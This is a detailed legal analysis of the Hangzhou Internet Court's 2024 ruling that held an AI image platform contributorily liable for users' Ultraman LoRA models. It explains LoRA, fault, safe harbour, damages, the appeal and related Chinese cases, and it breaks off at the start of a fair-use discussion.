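# The Hangzhou Internet Court's Ultraman LoRA case: parties, facts and first-instance judgment

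## The parties, the platform and the Ultraman models

On 25 September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held the operator of an AI image platform liable for helping its users infringe copyright in Ultraman, a Japanese superhero who first appeared on television in 1966. The court ordered the operator to delete the infringing pictures and the small add-on models that produced them, and to pay RMB 30,000 (about US$4,200).

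The plaintiff, Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. ("the licensee"), held a licence to Ultraman in China. It also uses the English name Shanghai Character License Administrative Co., or SCLA. The defendant, Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology Co., Ltd., ran an image service called Tentacle AI (触手AI). The court did not name either company when it publicised the case. A case entry by the law firm CMS gives their full names, and YaoWang's *Landmark Ruling On AI-Generated Content And Copyright Infringement In China* (2025) names the service. The court is one of three that China created for disputes arising on the internet; the others are in Beijing and Guangzhou.

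The licensee filed its suit on 20 February 2024, and the court registered it as (2024)浙0192民初1587号. The number gives the year, Zhejiang province, a court code, the case type (first-instance civil) and a serial number. The court gave judgment on 25 September. The licensee appealed, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December. The Hangzhou Internet Court released a commentary on the case on 10 February 2025, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Hangzhou Internet Court issued a ruling finding artificial intelligence platform liable*, gives that date for the ruling itself, which cannot be right because the appeal had ended six weeks earlier.

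Only summaries and quotations of the judgment are openly available. The legal scholar Lou (2025), in *Develop-Fair Use for Artificial Intelligence*, quotes from both the first-instance and the appeal decisions. Two lawyers at the Chinese firm Jincheng Tongda, 蔡 and 邱 (2026), reproduce a longer passage in Chinese in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (a compliance checklist for companies that train AI models). The full judgment in a sister case is public, with an English translation. In that case, the Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) decided a suit by the same licensee against a different AI company on 8 February 2024. The case number, (2024) Yue 0192 Min Chu No. 113, is similar to the Hangzhou one but can be distinguished by "Yue", which stands for Guangdong province.

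### Which rights the licensee held

Accounts of the Hangzhou case disagree about who sued and in what capacity. Digital Policy Alert names Tsuburaya Productions, the Japanese company behind Ultraman, as the plaintiff. Aaron Wininger, working only from the anonymised announcement, presumed the same in China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*. CMS and YaoWang identify the right company but call it the copyright holder. Lou states more precisely that the plaintiff held "exclusive authorization" for the copyrights in the Ultraman character images. The plaintiff was therefore a licensee, and Tsuburaya remained the owner.

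According to Tse's (2024) summary of the Guangzhou judgment, *Generative artificial intelligence services infringed rights of reproduction and adaptation*, Tsuburaya owns the copyright in the Ultraman series and registered its Ultraman pictures with the Chinese copyright office. It granted SCLA the exclusive right to reproduce the works and make derivative works in China, along with the right to enforce the copyrights. HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies* gives SCLA's Chinese name as 上海新创华文化发展有限公司, or Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd., the plaintiff in the Hangzhou case.

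It is fairly safe to infer that the licensee relied on the same licence in Hangzhou, because both suits concerned artworks of the Ultraman images and it filed the second only twelve days after winning the first. The enforcement right also explains how a Shanghai company could sue in its own name over a character it did not own.

### How a LoRA model works

The add-on models in the case were LoRA models. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft to adapt large language models with little compute, and described in *LoRA* (2021).

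A neural network stores what it has learned as weights: numbers in large tables, or matrices, by which the network multiplies its input. Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training for a special purpose, changes all of the weights and leaves the trainer with a second model as big as the first. Hu and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only an addition to them. If W is one of the original matrices, the adapted matrix is

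W' = W + BA

Suppose W has d rows and k columns. Then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so that their product BA has the same shape as W and the two add up entry by entry. The number r is the rank, and the person who trains the model can keep it very small. At the start B contains only zeros, and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. Training then adjusts A and B and leaves W alone. (In practice a constant also scales the addition up or down.)

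A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has 1,000,000 entries. With a rank of 8, B (1,000 × 8) and A (8 × 1,000) have 8,000 entries each, for a total of 16,000, or 1.6% of the original. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as r × (d + k). Using fewer entries restricts training, because every column of BA is a mixture of the same eight columns of B, so most conceivable changes to W are impossible. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model seldom needs more freedom than this. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. In one set-up, the file stored for each adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

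Their experiments were all on text, but the arithmetic works for any layer that multiplies by a matrix, and image generators have many such layers. Small files are also easy to share. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing stock of ready-made LoRA models on public sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. A LoRA model produces nothing until someone adds it to a base model, the general image generator it modifies. Lou compares it to a "small plug-in" that keeps the pictures consistently in the Ultraman style, and this consistency later counted against the platform.

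### From uploaded pictures to new ones

Tentacle AI could generate pictures from text prompts or other pictures, and it let users train models online. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, give the most detailed list of what the users did.

To make an Ultraman model, a user chose the option to create a model and uploaded Ultraman pictures. The user then picked one of the available base models (called "Checkpoints"), set the training parameters and ran the training. This produced a LoRA model with a style close to that of the Ultraman works. Its cover picture and sample pictures were substantially similar to Ultraman, which in copyright law means that they reproduced enough of the original's protected expression to count as copies. The user could save the model, apply it, publish it on the platform or share it through a link.

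Once an Ultraman LoRA model was published, other users could generate pictures with it without collecting images or training a model themselves. A user selected a base model, added the Ultraman LoRA model, typed a prompt, adjusted some parameters and got another picture substantially similar to Ultraman. The platform let the user save, publish or download the picture, or share a link to it. Lou also describes a method in which a user uploaded Ultraman pictures with a prompt, and a base model worked from both. This appears to be the picture-to-picture function, and it needed no LoRA model.

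The accounts differ on whether users could download the models as well as the pictures. Hogan Lovells and China IP Law Update say they could, while Ma and colleagues mention downloading only for the pictures. The difference matters somewhat in practice, because a platform can delete a model from its own servers but cannot recall copies that users have downloaded.

Ultraman pictures and Ultraman LoRA models appeared on the platform's homepage and under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works". In the Chinese entertainment industry, "IP" means a well-known character or franchise. Hogan Lovells goes further than the other accounts, writing that the platform promoted the models there.

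The platform earned its money by selling users memberships and points. It also rewarded them for publishing models they had trained, sharing links and inviting friends. A published Ultraman model had some value to the business because other users could generate images with it, and the platform had offered an incentive to publish it.

### The right at stake and the forms of liability

Chinese copyright law divides an owner's control over a work into separate rights. The licensee had won in Guangzhou on the rights of reproduction and adaptation, but its copyright claim in Hangzhou concerned the right of communication through information networks, which some translators call the "information network dissemination right". The English text of the 2020 amendment to the Copyright Law (China Daily, 2020) defines this as the right to make a work available to the public, by wire or wireless means,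 so that people can reach it at a time and place they choose. It covers posting a picture on a public web page, for example, but not broadcasting, which falls under a different right.

On its face, the right the plaintiff chose to assert covers putting Ultraman pictures online but not copying them to train a model. The claim therefore concerned the publishing stage, and the court could decide it without first deciding whether the training was lawful.

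A person infringes copyright directly by doing, without permission, something the law reserves to the copyright owner. Contributory infringement means helping someone else infringe. Chinese law treats it as a form of assisting a tort, or civil wrong, and it requires fault. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, summarise the Chinese decisions on generative AI as holding a platform liable for contributory infringement only if it knew or should have known of its users' infringement and failed to take timely and effective measures. "Should have known" means that the infringement was apparent enough for a reasonable operator to have noticed it, so a court can find fault without proof that anyone at the company actually knew.

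The safe harbour shields an online service from damages for what its users post, provided that the service is not at fault and acts once notified of an infringement. YaoWang adds the usual condition that the service must not actively take part. This is easy enough to apply to a site that only stores uploads. Tentacle AI also supplied the means of turning uploads into new pictures, and the parties disagreed about whether it could still claim the protection.

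### What each side argued

The licensee sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and accounts of the copyright claim differ somewhat. China IP Law Update reports that the licensee accused the platform of training on the uploaded images and then placing infringing pictures and models online itself, which would be direct infringement. CMS reports that the licensee accused the platform of failing to block unlicensed training and sharing, and so making infringement possible on a mass scale, which is a contributory theory. The licensee may well have pleaded both, and the court ruled on both.

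The second claim was based on the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which concerns business conduct that breaches good faith and commercial ethics. The licensee objected to any use of generative AI to train Ultraman models and generate Ultraman pictures. It pointed to 18 pictures and models that appear to have resembled Ultraman without being plain copies, though Hogan Lovells's English is somewhat awkward on this point.

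According to CMS, the licensee demanded that the platform stop offering training and publishing services for Ultraman models, delete all related models, pictures, materials and data, and block the character and its keywords across the entire platform. The licensee also claimed RMB 300,000 and eventually received RMB 30,000.

The platform answered that it was only a service provider. It said it had integrated open-source model code from third parties and deployed it for its users. It had supplied no training data, prompts or original pictures, and users had uploaded every Ultraman image on their own initiative. It argued that its training and generation tools were neutral and had many lawful uses, and that offering them did not amount to an intention to help infringers. It therefore claimed the safe harbour. It added that a court should not judge the same conduct under both copyright law and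 unfair competition law.

The platform's argument about who supplied the pictures was stronger than its argument about its own precautions. The licensee seems to have had no evidence against the first. For the second, according to CMS, the platform relied on intellectual-property clauses in its user agreement and on a procedure for taking down content after a complaint. But the agreement also stated that the platform would not review what users uploaded and published, and Hogan Lovells report that the evidence did not clearly show a complaints channel in any conspicuous place on the site.

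## Why the platform was liable for helping users, not for infringing directly

A platform can be liable for helping with an infringement only if somebody else committed it, so the court first had to consider what the users had done. They had made Ultraman pictures and Ultraman LoRA models available to others without the licensee's permission. The right of communication through information networks clearly covers sharing the pictures. The models are less straightforward because a LoRA file contains numbers and no pictures, but the published models carried cover or sample pictures that were substantially similar to Ultraman. The licensee did not sue any of these users (CMS lists the platform company as the only defendant), so the court established their infringement in their absence.

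### Who provided the works

The court accepted that an AI platform can infringe directly if it carries out an act reserved to the copyright owner. According to China IP Law Update, the court found that this platform had not done so, because no evidence proved that it had provided the infringing works jointly with its users, and it had not itself carried out any act covered by the right of communication. The users had chosen the pictures, trained the models and decided whether to publish.

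The word "jointly" rules out one basis for direct liability. A platform that had arranged with its users to supply Ultraman pictures could have counted as a provider alongside them. The closest thing to such an arrangement was the reward scheme, but it seems to have rewarded users for publishing models of any kind, not Ultraman models in particular.

The legal scholar 熊 (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (on the copyright liability of generative AI platforms), supports the same result by separating generation from publication. The system delivers each generated picture only to the user who asked for it. The public gets access only if that user publishes it, so the user is the one who communicates the work. This argument is convincing for the right the licensee asserted, but it does not settle who makes the copy when the system generates a picture, which is a question about the right of reproduction.

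### No general duty to review uploads

The court held that the platform could still be liable for assisting a tort through what its users published, but only if it was at fault for the specific infringement. The court also held that the platform did not necessarily have to review training pictures or generated pictures in advance. If it had a duty to check everything, it would be at fault whenever it missed something, and the later factors would hardly matter.

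China IP Law Update's translation of the court's summary gives no article numbers, but the court's conclusion follows the wording of Article 1197 of the Civil Code. Under that article, a network service provider is jointly liable with a user if it knows or should know that the user is infringing through its service and fails to take necessary measures. More specific rules appear in the State Council's Regulations on the right of communication through information networks, which contain the copyright safe harbour, and in the Supreme People's Court's Provisions on civil disputes over that right. Under Article 9 of the Provisions, courts decide whether a provider should have known by weighing factors that include the nature of the service, how likely it is to lead to infringement, the provider's ability to manage information, and the preventive measures it took.

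熊 notes that the court called generative AI a "new type" of network service but judged it entirely by these existing standards. Song and Wang, on the blog of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, call the case the first in which a Chinese court found a generative AI platform contributorily liable. But the rules the court applied were already familiar from disputes over video sites and online storage.

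### The facts that put the platform at fault

The court first considered the platform's business. The platform had modified a general algorithm from open-source developers for particular uses, offered the result directly to consumers and earned money from it. The court reasoned that such a company should understand the content in its field of application well enough to take care over it. It contrasted the platform with the providers of the open-source model, who do not take part in the commercial service in this way.

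The court also found that the platform benefited directly from its creative services, through membership fees and the incentives for publishing models. The fees are weak evidence by themselves, since users pay the same membership whatever their pictures show. The incentives are stronger evidence because they rewarded publication, which was how users infringed. Neither was specific to Ultraman, and the appeal court later rejected the licensee's claim that the service was targeted training on the character. According to Hogan Lovells, the appeal court found that the system produced Ultraman content only when particular users supplied Ultraman material.

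Ultraman's fame and the visibility of the infringing material connected the platform's general business to the specific infringement. Anyone browsing the homepage or the relevant categories would have come across several infringing pictures, and the covers and samples of the LoRA models also showed the character. It was enough that the operator could hardly look at its own site without seeing these items, so the court did not need to find that an employee had chosen them for display.

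The court accepted that a platform generally cannot identify or control what users will get from a generative model, because the output is partly random. A base model given the same prompt twice may return two quite different pictures. But an Ultraman LoRA model reliably reproduces the character's features, whatever else the user types, so the court concluded that the platform was better able to identify the results and intervene.

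This is probably the most original part of the judgment, and it makes practical sense. A platform can stop infringing pictures from a published LoRA model by checking its cover image and removing one file, whereas with an ordinary image generator it would have to deal with countless prompts. The court added that other users could apply the same model repeatedly, so the platform should have foreseen that the infringement would spread.

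Lastly, the court found that the platform had done very little to prevent infringement before the licensee sued. It cited the user agreement, in which the platform disclaimed all review. Counting this disclaimer against the platform makes more sense given that its own homepage displayed the infringing content. On its own, the disclaimer would be an odd thing to hold against a company that had no general duty to review.

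### Blocking after the suit and the failed safe harbour

After it learned of the lawsuit, the platform blocked Ultraman content and introduced a background review for intellectual property. The court relied on these measures because a person is at fault for an omission only if they could have acted, and the measures showed that the platform had a practical way to identify Ultraman among everything its users made. It concluded that the platform had been able to take precautions and had failed to take those that matched the technical level at the time of the infringement. YaoWang treats this failure to act despite having the ability as a key factor in the ruling.

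The safe harbour does not protect a service that was already at fault before it received any notice. Under the "red flag" principle, a service must act on obvious infringement without waiting for a complaint. The court found that the platform should have known about the infringement, so removing the content after the suit was too late to restore the protection.

The platform said it had a takedown procedure, while the court found that the evidence did not clearly show a conspicuous complaints channel. Both can be true if the procedure existed but was hard to find. A prominent channel would have removed one of the facts against the platform, but the platform would probably still have been liable because of what was on its homepage.

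### The Guangzhou Ultraman judgment

Seven months earlier, the Guangzhou Internet Court had ruled for the same licensee on different grounds. The defendant there ran a website, called Tab in the judgment, whose AI drawing function relied on a third party's model. According to 蔡 and 邱, a user who typed an instruction such as "generate an Ultraman" received a picture substantially similar to the character. The court found that the pictures copied Ultraman's original expression wholly or in part, and that some kept that expression while adding new features. It held that the defendant had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation.

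The Guangzhou court also found that the defendant had neglected its duty of care, because it had no complaints mechanism, did not warn users against infringing copyright and did not label its pictures conspicuously as AI-generated. Xinmin Weekly (2025) reports that the court found breaches of two sets of administrative rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services and the provisions on "deep synthesis" (roughly, synthetic media). The court ordered the defendant to take technical measures such as keyword filtering and to pay RMB 10,000.

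Commentators disagree on whether the Guangzhou judgment is consistent with the Hangzhou one. 熊 thinks the courts gave inconsistent answers to the same kind of dispute, with Guangzhou in effect treating the platform as a content provider and Hangzhou treating it as a service provider. 熊 attributes this to the Interim Measures, which define the operator as a service provider in one article and give it the responsibilities of a content producer in another. 熊 argues that courts should not use these rules directly to decide copyright liability because they are public law.

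Ma and colleagues see a consensus among Chinese courts that platforms are not directly liable when users supply the data and prompts and then publish the results. This does not fit their own summary of the Guangzhou case, in which the platform itself infringed. Li and colleagues reconcile the cases better by treating direct control over generation as an exception to the general rule. They read Guangzhou as a case of direct liability because the system had generated the pictures autonomously.

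The two outcomes are compatible because the courts ruled on different rights and the users played different roles. Users in Guangzhou did not have to supply any Ultraman pictures, whereas those in Hangzhou had uploaded the pictures and trained the models. The reasoning is harder to reconcile, because Tentacle AI's system also generated a new picture each time a user applied an Ultraman LoRA model. If the licensee had relied on the right of reproduction in Hangzhou, the court would have had to decide whether the user or the platform made that copy, and the Guangzhou judgment would have been an unfavourable precedent for the platform.

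### The Medusa case

A later case in Shanghai had more similar facts, but the court did not hold the platform liable. A user surnamed Li used a platform's training function to train two LoRA models on more than twenty pictures of Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens* (also translated as *Fights Break Sphere*). Li published and sold the models, which other users could then use to generate pictures substantially similar to the character. The copyright owner sued both Li and the platform, whereas the licensee in Hangzhou sued only the platform.

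The Shanghai Jinshan District People's Court gave judgment on 3 November 2025. OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025) reports that the court found Li had infringed the rights of reproduction and communication through information networks, and ordered Li to pay RMB 50,000. The court rejected the adaptation right claim because Li had contributed too little creative input. According to the case entry *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, the court cleared the platform because it had given users notices about their obligations, set up complaint and review mechanisms, promptly removed the infringing models, updated its screening and forwarded the owner's notices.

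The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld the result on 29 April 2026, though it took a narrower view of when training copies a work. According to 蔡 and 邱, the court cleared the platform because it had provided technical services and had not itself copied or spread anything infringing. The court also reasoned that deciding whether the generated pictures were substantially similar to Medusa took considerable judgement, so the platform would not have noticed the infringement with ordinary attention. The platform had also taken the necessary measures both before and after the owner's notice.

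| | Hangzhou (Ultraman) | Shanghai (Medusa) |
|---|---|---|
| Obviousness | Obvious: a famous character on the homepage and on model covers | Not obvious to someone paying ordinary attention |
| Review before publication | None; the user agreement disclaimed it | Review of LoRA models; the platform blocked plainly unlawful content |
| Complaint channel | The platform claimed a takedown procedure; the court found no clear evidence of a conspicuous channel | Report function on the model page |
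| Response to notice | Blocking and background review after the suit | Prompt deletion, blocking and unlinking; updated screening |
| Result for the platform | Contributory infringement; RMB 30,000 | Not liable |

All four differences in the table favour the Medusa platform, so the comparison cannot show which one decided the outcome. Obviousness looks the most important, because it determines whether the platform had to act before anyone complained. A character's fame alone does not make infringement obvious. MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) calls Medusa a popular character, yet the appeal court did not expect the platform to spot the resemblance.

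*AI侵权怎么判* (上观新闻, 2026) reports a simpler explanation that Tang Ruoyu, a judge at the Jinshan court, gave at a press conference in November 2026. Tang said that the safe harbour in the Civil Code covers AI platforms, and that a platform that removes infringing content promptly after notice owes no damages. This rule alone would also have protected Tentacle AI, if the lawsuit was the first notice it received. The condition that the platform must not have been at fault earlier explains the difference between the cases.

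Platforms have no general duty to review content in advance, and neither the Shanghai courts nor the Hangzhou court imposed one. But the Shanghai courts counted advance review in the platform's favour, while the Hangzhou court counted the lack of it against the platform. A cautious operator would therefore review LoRA models before publication anyway.

### The objection from hindsight

Precautions look easier after a lawsuit because the operator then has the character's name and examples of the pictures, and can block them with a short list of keywords. Before the suit, it would have had to think of Ultraman among thousands of other characters. If blocking the pictures later proves that a platform could have blocked them earlier, almost any platform that responds responsibly to a complaint creates evidence against itself, while one that does nothing may look less able to prevent infringement.

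熊's account of the technology strengthens this objection. Platforms cannot know in advance what users will type, and users can find ways around blocked words. Engineers also cannot yet explain why a model sometimes reproduces a protected work. 熊 warns that strict duties push platforms to filter too much, which restricts lawful uses and hurts the smaller companies least able to afford filtering.

The court assessed what the platform could have done by the technical level at the time of the infringement, not at the date of the judgment. Keyword blocking and looking at cover pictures do not depend on any recent invention, so the platform could have acted earlier. To find that it should have thought of doing so, the court relied on Ultraman's fame and the display on the homepage. Because the platform was already showing Ultraman to its visitors, it did not have to anticipate which of thousands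 of characters users might copy.

熊's position could cover a case like this one. 熊 would require a platform to modify its model where evidence shows that a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing content, but only after the pattern has appeared. An Ultraman LoRA model is made to produce such a pattern, and removing the LoRA is much easier than modifying a base model.

The worry about discouraging responsible conduct remains, because the platform's blocking after the suit counted against it under copyright law. The appeal court eased that worry when it rejected the separate unfair competition claim, counting the same measures in the platform's favour as a sign of a proactive attitude.

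### A LoRA model of an obscure character

If a user had trained the LoRA model on a little-known character from an out-of-print comic, and it sat on the user's own page, outside "Recommendations" and "IP Works", the platform would probably not be liable before it received a notice. This is an inference, since neither the Hangzhou court nor the Shanghai courts decided such a case. The platform's business and income would be the same, and the model would reproduce the character just as reliably. But the operator could tell from the stable output only that the model depicts a particular character, not whether the user had drawn that character or it belonged to someone else. Without fame or a prominent display, there would be little to show that the platform should have known about the infringement.

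A case that the Supreme People's Court published in September 2026 as a model for other courts supports the same conclusion. 人民法院报's *守好网络法治防线 护航数字经济行稳致远* (2026) describes an AI search engine whose top result for two television dramas was a link to infringing copies on a third party's storage service. The operator removed the links on the day it heard from the rights holder. The court found no direct infringement, because the operator had not uploaded the links, and no contributory infringement, because the search engine could not recognise infringing material automatically and the operator had acted promptly. The comparison is imperfect, because a search engine does not host what it finds or reward people for publishing it. The owner of the obscure character would also need a way to reach the platform, and an operator that hid its complaints channel, or had none, would have a weaker claim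 of ignorance.

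## What the platform had to stop, delete and pay

Because the court found the platform at fault, the licensee was entitled to orders against it and to money, but the court granted much less than the licensee had asked for. The requests below come from CMS, and the orders mainly from Ma and colleagues, who describe them in the most detail.

| The licensee asked for | Result |
|---|---|
| An end to training and publishing services for Ultraman models | Granted for publishing and applying the models; the order as reported does not mention training |
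| Deletion of all related models, images, materials and data | Granted only for the infringing pictures and LoRA models that users had generated and published |
| Blocking of the character and its keywords across the platform | A general order to take the measures needed to prevent infringement effectively |
| RMB 300,000 | RMB 30,000 |
| A finding of unfair competition | Not examined at first instance; rejected on appeal |

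### The orders

The court's order does not mention training. This is consistent with the right the licensee asserted, which does not cover models that users keep private. The court would have needed another legal basis, such as the right of reproduction, to stop the platform from offering any training of Ultraman models. It refused to order the deletion of all Ultraman material because users could use some of it lawfully.

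The preventive order seems to have let the platform choose its method, whereas the Guangzhou court had specified keyword filtering. The platform had already blocked Ultraman content and begun reviewing uploads after the suit, so it may have needed to do little more than keep those measures in place.

An order to prevent infringement is in slight tension with the court's view that platforms have no general duty to review uploads, but the two are compatible if the order covers only Ultraman, because the operator then knows which character to look for. Preventing infringement "effectively" is still difficult, since a user can rename a model or describe the character without naming it. The legal scholar Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (on damages against providers of generative AI), argues that a duty to take necessary measures is not a guarantee that infringing content will never reappear.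 Xu would judge the measures by the provider's business model and the state of the technology. On that view, a platform that blocked the name and checked cover pictures could comply even if an occasional infringing model got through.

### How the court may have set the sum

The licensee claimed RMB 300,000 for economic losses and reasonable expenses, and the court awarded it RMB 30,000 for both, a tenth of the claim. Nobody who has summarised the judgment explains how the court arrived at that figure, which factors it weighed, or how much of the award was for expenses.

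Under Article 54 of the Copyright Law, a court can award the owner's actual loss or the infringer's gain. If both are hard to calculate, it can base damages on the licence fee. If it cannot establish the fee either, it sets statutory damages of between RMB 500 and RMB 5 million according to the circumstances. The court adds the owner's reasonable expenses to the damages. Even if the whole RMB 30,000 had been damages, it would have been 0.6% of the statutory maximum.

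The Hangzhou court probably used statutory damages, because the other methods work badly for generative AI. Xu goes through them in turn:

- **Actual loss.** Courts usually multiply the copies the owner failed to sell by the profit on each. A generated picture does not replace a sale in any such countable way.
- **The infringer's gain.** Only the extra profit from the infringement counts. A provider's logs may show how often users generated a character, but there is no market price for one such picture. If a court instead divides up the provider's total profit by the share of infringing pictures, one owner's part is tiny.
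- **The licence fee.** Fees for AI uses have not settled at any level, and fees for older uses are a poor guide.

Tentacle AI's membership fees raise the same difficulty.

According to Xu, courts setting statutory damages consider the infringer's conduct and degree of fault, the type of work and its fame, the harm, and how long the infringement lasted. For an AI provider, they also consider what it did once it knew of the infringement. Xu thinks the sums should generally be low, because providers are usually careless rather than malicious and a generated picture reaches only the user who asked for it. The second reason does not hold in the Hangzhou case, where the pictures were on the homepage and anyone could reuse the models. This could explain why the licensee got three times the RMB 10,000 it had won in Guangzhou, though that is a guess. Ran, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *China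 GenAI Litigation Update* that the Guangzhou court considered the provider's fault only when it set damages.

Legal Daily (2026), in *改名“搬运”AI微短剧是否构成侵权？* (on whether reposting an AI micro-drama under a new name infringes copyright), describes a recent Wuhan case in which a company took all 47 episodes of another company's series, retitled them and inserted advertisements. The owner noticed within a day of the release. Neither side proved a loss, a gain or a licence fee, so the court weighed the length of the series (about an hour), how widely the copy had spread, its timing during the series' most popular period, the duration of the infringement and the defendant's fault. It awarded RMB 20,000, including expenses. The Wuhan defendant had copied and published an entire work itself, yet it had to pay less than Tentacle AI did for helping its users. By this comparison the Hangzhou award was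 not unusually low, although the user in the Medusa case had to pay RMB 50,000.

The licensee sued only the platform, so the platform must pay the whole sum. Hogan Lovells notes that the court did not clearly divide responsibility among the platform, its users and the developers of the underlying tools. The firm adds that responsibility might be divided differently if someone used such tools commercially on a large scale.

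### Whether RMB 30,000 deters

RMB 30,000 is a small business expense, and the licensee may well have spent more than that on lawyers over two instances. Xu points out more generally that a provider of generative AI can infringe the rights of many owners while doing little harm to each, and that few of them will sue. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform hosts models of 1,000 protected characters, one owner in a hundred sues, and each wins RMB 30,000. The platform pays RMB 300,000 in total, or RMB 300 per character, which may be less than it would cost to review the models. Xu concludes that private damages alone cannot prevent this kind of infringement and that regulators need to impose administrative penalties as well.

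*AI voice service ordered to pay miHoYo $112K* (Zotomayor, 2026) reports an award of about US$112,000 to the company behind the game *Genshin Impact*. The AI service had reproduced the voices of 63 characters and had used and altered their illustrations and animations to promote its voice packs. Spread evenly, the award comes to about US$1,800 per character, less than half of what the licensee received for Ultraman. The total therefore seems to be larger than in the Ultraman case because more characters were involved, and it does not suggest that courts have become more severe.

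The orders arguably matter more than the money. Xu believes that victims of generative AI most want to stop the infringement from happening again, and a company that lives by licensing a character has an obvious interest in removing free substitutes. Deleting some files is easy for the platform, but keeping Ultraman off the site takes continuing work. If Ultraman models reappeared on its homepage, the operator could hardly claim that it had failed to notice them.

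This reply is convincing for the licensee but weaker for other copyright owners, because the orders protect only Ultraman. A platform has to review models of other characters only to the extent that it expects their owners to sue, so the problem of small awards and few lawsuits remains.

### The unfair competition claim and the appeal

The licensee appealed on 28 October 2024. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court dismissed the appeal on 30 December, in case (2024) Zhe 01 Min Zhong 10332, and the judgment became final. Song and Wang date the decision to 20 December, but CMS, Hogan Lovells, Lou, and Li and colleagues all give the 30th, so the earlier date is probably a mistake.

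The appeal judgment dealt mainly with unfair competition. The licensee had good reason to pursue this claim, which also covered training that never led to publication and the 18 pictures and models that were not plain copies. If the claim had succeeded, the licensee might have obtained some of the wider orders it could not get under the right of communication.

Accounts differ on how the first-instance court handled the unfair competition claim. According to China IP Law Update, which worked from the Hangzhou Internet Court's own announcement, the court did not need to consider the claim once it had found copyright infringement. Lou and Hogan Lovells agree. YaoWang, which does not specify the court, says the claim failed because the platform's business model aimed to extend the uses of generative AI and encourage users' creativity, which was compatible with good faith and commercial ethics.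 These reasons closely resemble those that Hogan Lovells attributes to the appeal court, so they almost certainly come from the appeal judgment.

The appeal court held that the licensee's complaint about the 18 items rested on its copyright in the Ultraman series, so the Copyright Law should govern it. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law only supplements copyright protection, and a court should not use it to judge the same infringement again. The platform had argued this from the start.

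The appeal court's point about judging twice works well for pictures already found infringing, but less well for near-copies, which may not have infringed copyright at all. Its other point, that unfair competition law supplements copyright law, is more useful for near-copies. It implies that if a picture is too different from Ultraman to infringe copyright, an owner should not be able to get the same protection by calling the picture unfair competition. The appeal court does not seem to have said this explicitly.

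The court found too little evidence that the platform had meant to act in bad faith, gain an improper advantage over competitors or harm other businesses. The service produced Ultraman only when users supplied Ultraman material, and the platform had taken precautions after the suit. The court still expected platforms to have reasonable terms of use, guidance for users and effective monitoring, so that they can find and remove potentially infringing content in good time.

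The same business model counted against the platform under copyright law and in its favour on the unfair competition claim because the two claims required different kinds of fault. Carelessness was enough for contributory infringement, but unfair competition required something closer to dishonesty, and a company can be careless about its users' uploads without trying to cheat anyone.

Unfair competition claims over AI can succeed on different facts. In *AI 纠纷解决（二）* (on resolving AI disputes), Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026) of the law firm Han Kun describe a Shenzhen case in which the defendant used AI to scrape trading data from a simulated share-trading platform and offered its own members a "clone" service that placed real orders automatically. The court awarded RMB 19.5 million, 650 times the Ultraman award. In such cases, they write, courts ask whether the defendant harmed the plaintiff's competitive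 interests, breached commercial ethics and built its own advantage on the plaintiff's data. Tentacle AI, by contrast, had not taken the Ultraman pictures itself.

### The ruling's weight in later cases

Chinese courts do not have to follow earlier judgments, which Ran and colleagues describe as having only informational value. A court in another province can therefore disagree with the Hangzhou judgment and decide differently.

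In Zhejiang, the ruling carries more weight than that in practice. Ye and colleagues note that the Zhejiang High People's Court named it a typical intellectual property case for 2024, and that the Hangzhou Intermediate Court put it on a similar list. The National Law Review explains that the Supreme People's Court publishes typical cases so that courts apply the law consistently. The Zhejiang lists presumably serve the same purpose on a smaller scale. Trial judges in Hangzhou have another reason to follow the ruling, because the court that upheld it hears appeals from the city's lower courts.

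A typical case ranks below a guiding case, which the Supreme People's Court selects and other courts are supposed to refer to when deciding similar disputes. Ye and colleagues label the guiding cases they cite, but list the Ultraman ruling only as a typical case.

The appeal also adds less authority to the finding of fault than "upheld" suggests. The only appeal that Lou and Hogan Lovells mention is the licensee's, and the licensee had won on fault, so it had no reason to challenge that finding. In discussing fault, the appeal court said that courts should balance copyright protection against the development of AI, but the detailed reasoning comes from the Hangzhou Internet Court.

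Ran and colleagues, who compare only the two Ultraman cases, find two different approaches to liability and consider the law far from settled. At least outside Zhejiang, this is a safer reading than that of Li and colleagues, who go rather far in presenting the Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Medusa decisions as having established consistent principles.

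## Whether training on Ultraman pictures was fair use

The court discussed training only after finding the platform liable. 蔡 and 邱 point out that the court's remarks on fair use are in the judgment's section on remedies, where it had to explain why it would not order the deletion of all Ultraman data. Ye and colleagues add that the licensee based its request for deletion on the unauthorized use of Ultraman images in training.

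Zhang and Wang (2025), in *從技術本位到利益平衡* (on rebuilding the fair use test for model training), report that the Guangzhou court refused a similar request, to order the deletion of Ultraman from a training dataset, because the defendant had not trained a model. The Hangzhou court could not rely on that reason as easily, since Tentacle AI ran a training service for its users.

### The argument for fair use

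Fair use is use of a work that the law allows without the owner's permission. The court first considered the purpose of training. It said that generative AI, in principle, uses earlier works to study their ideas, feelings, language and style, and to extract rules, structures, patterns and trends that help it create new works. Training keeps the earlier works only temporarily and does not show them to the public.

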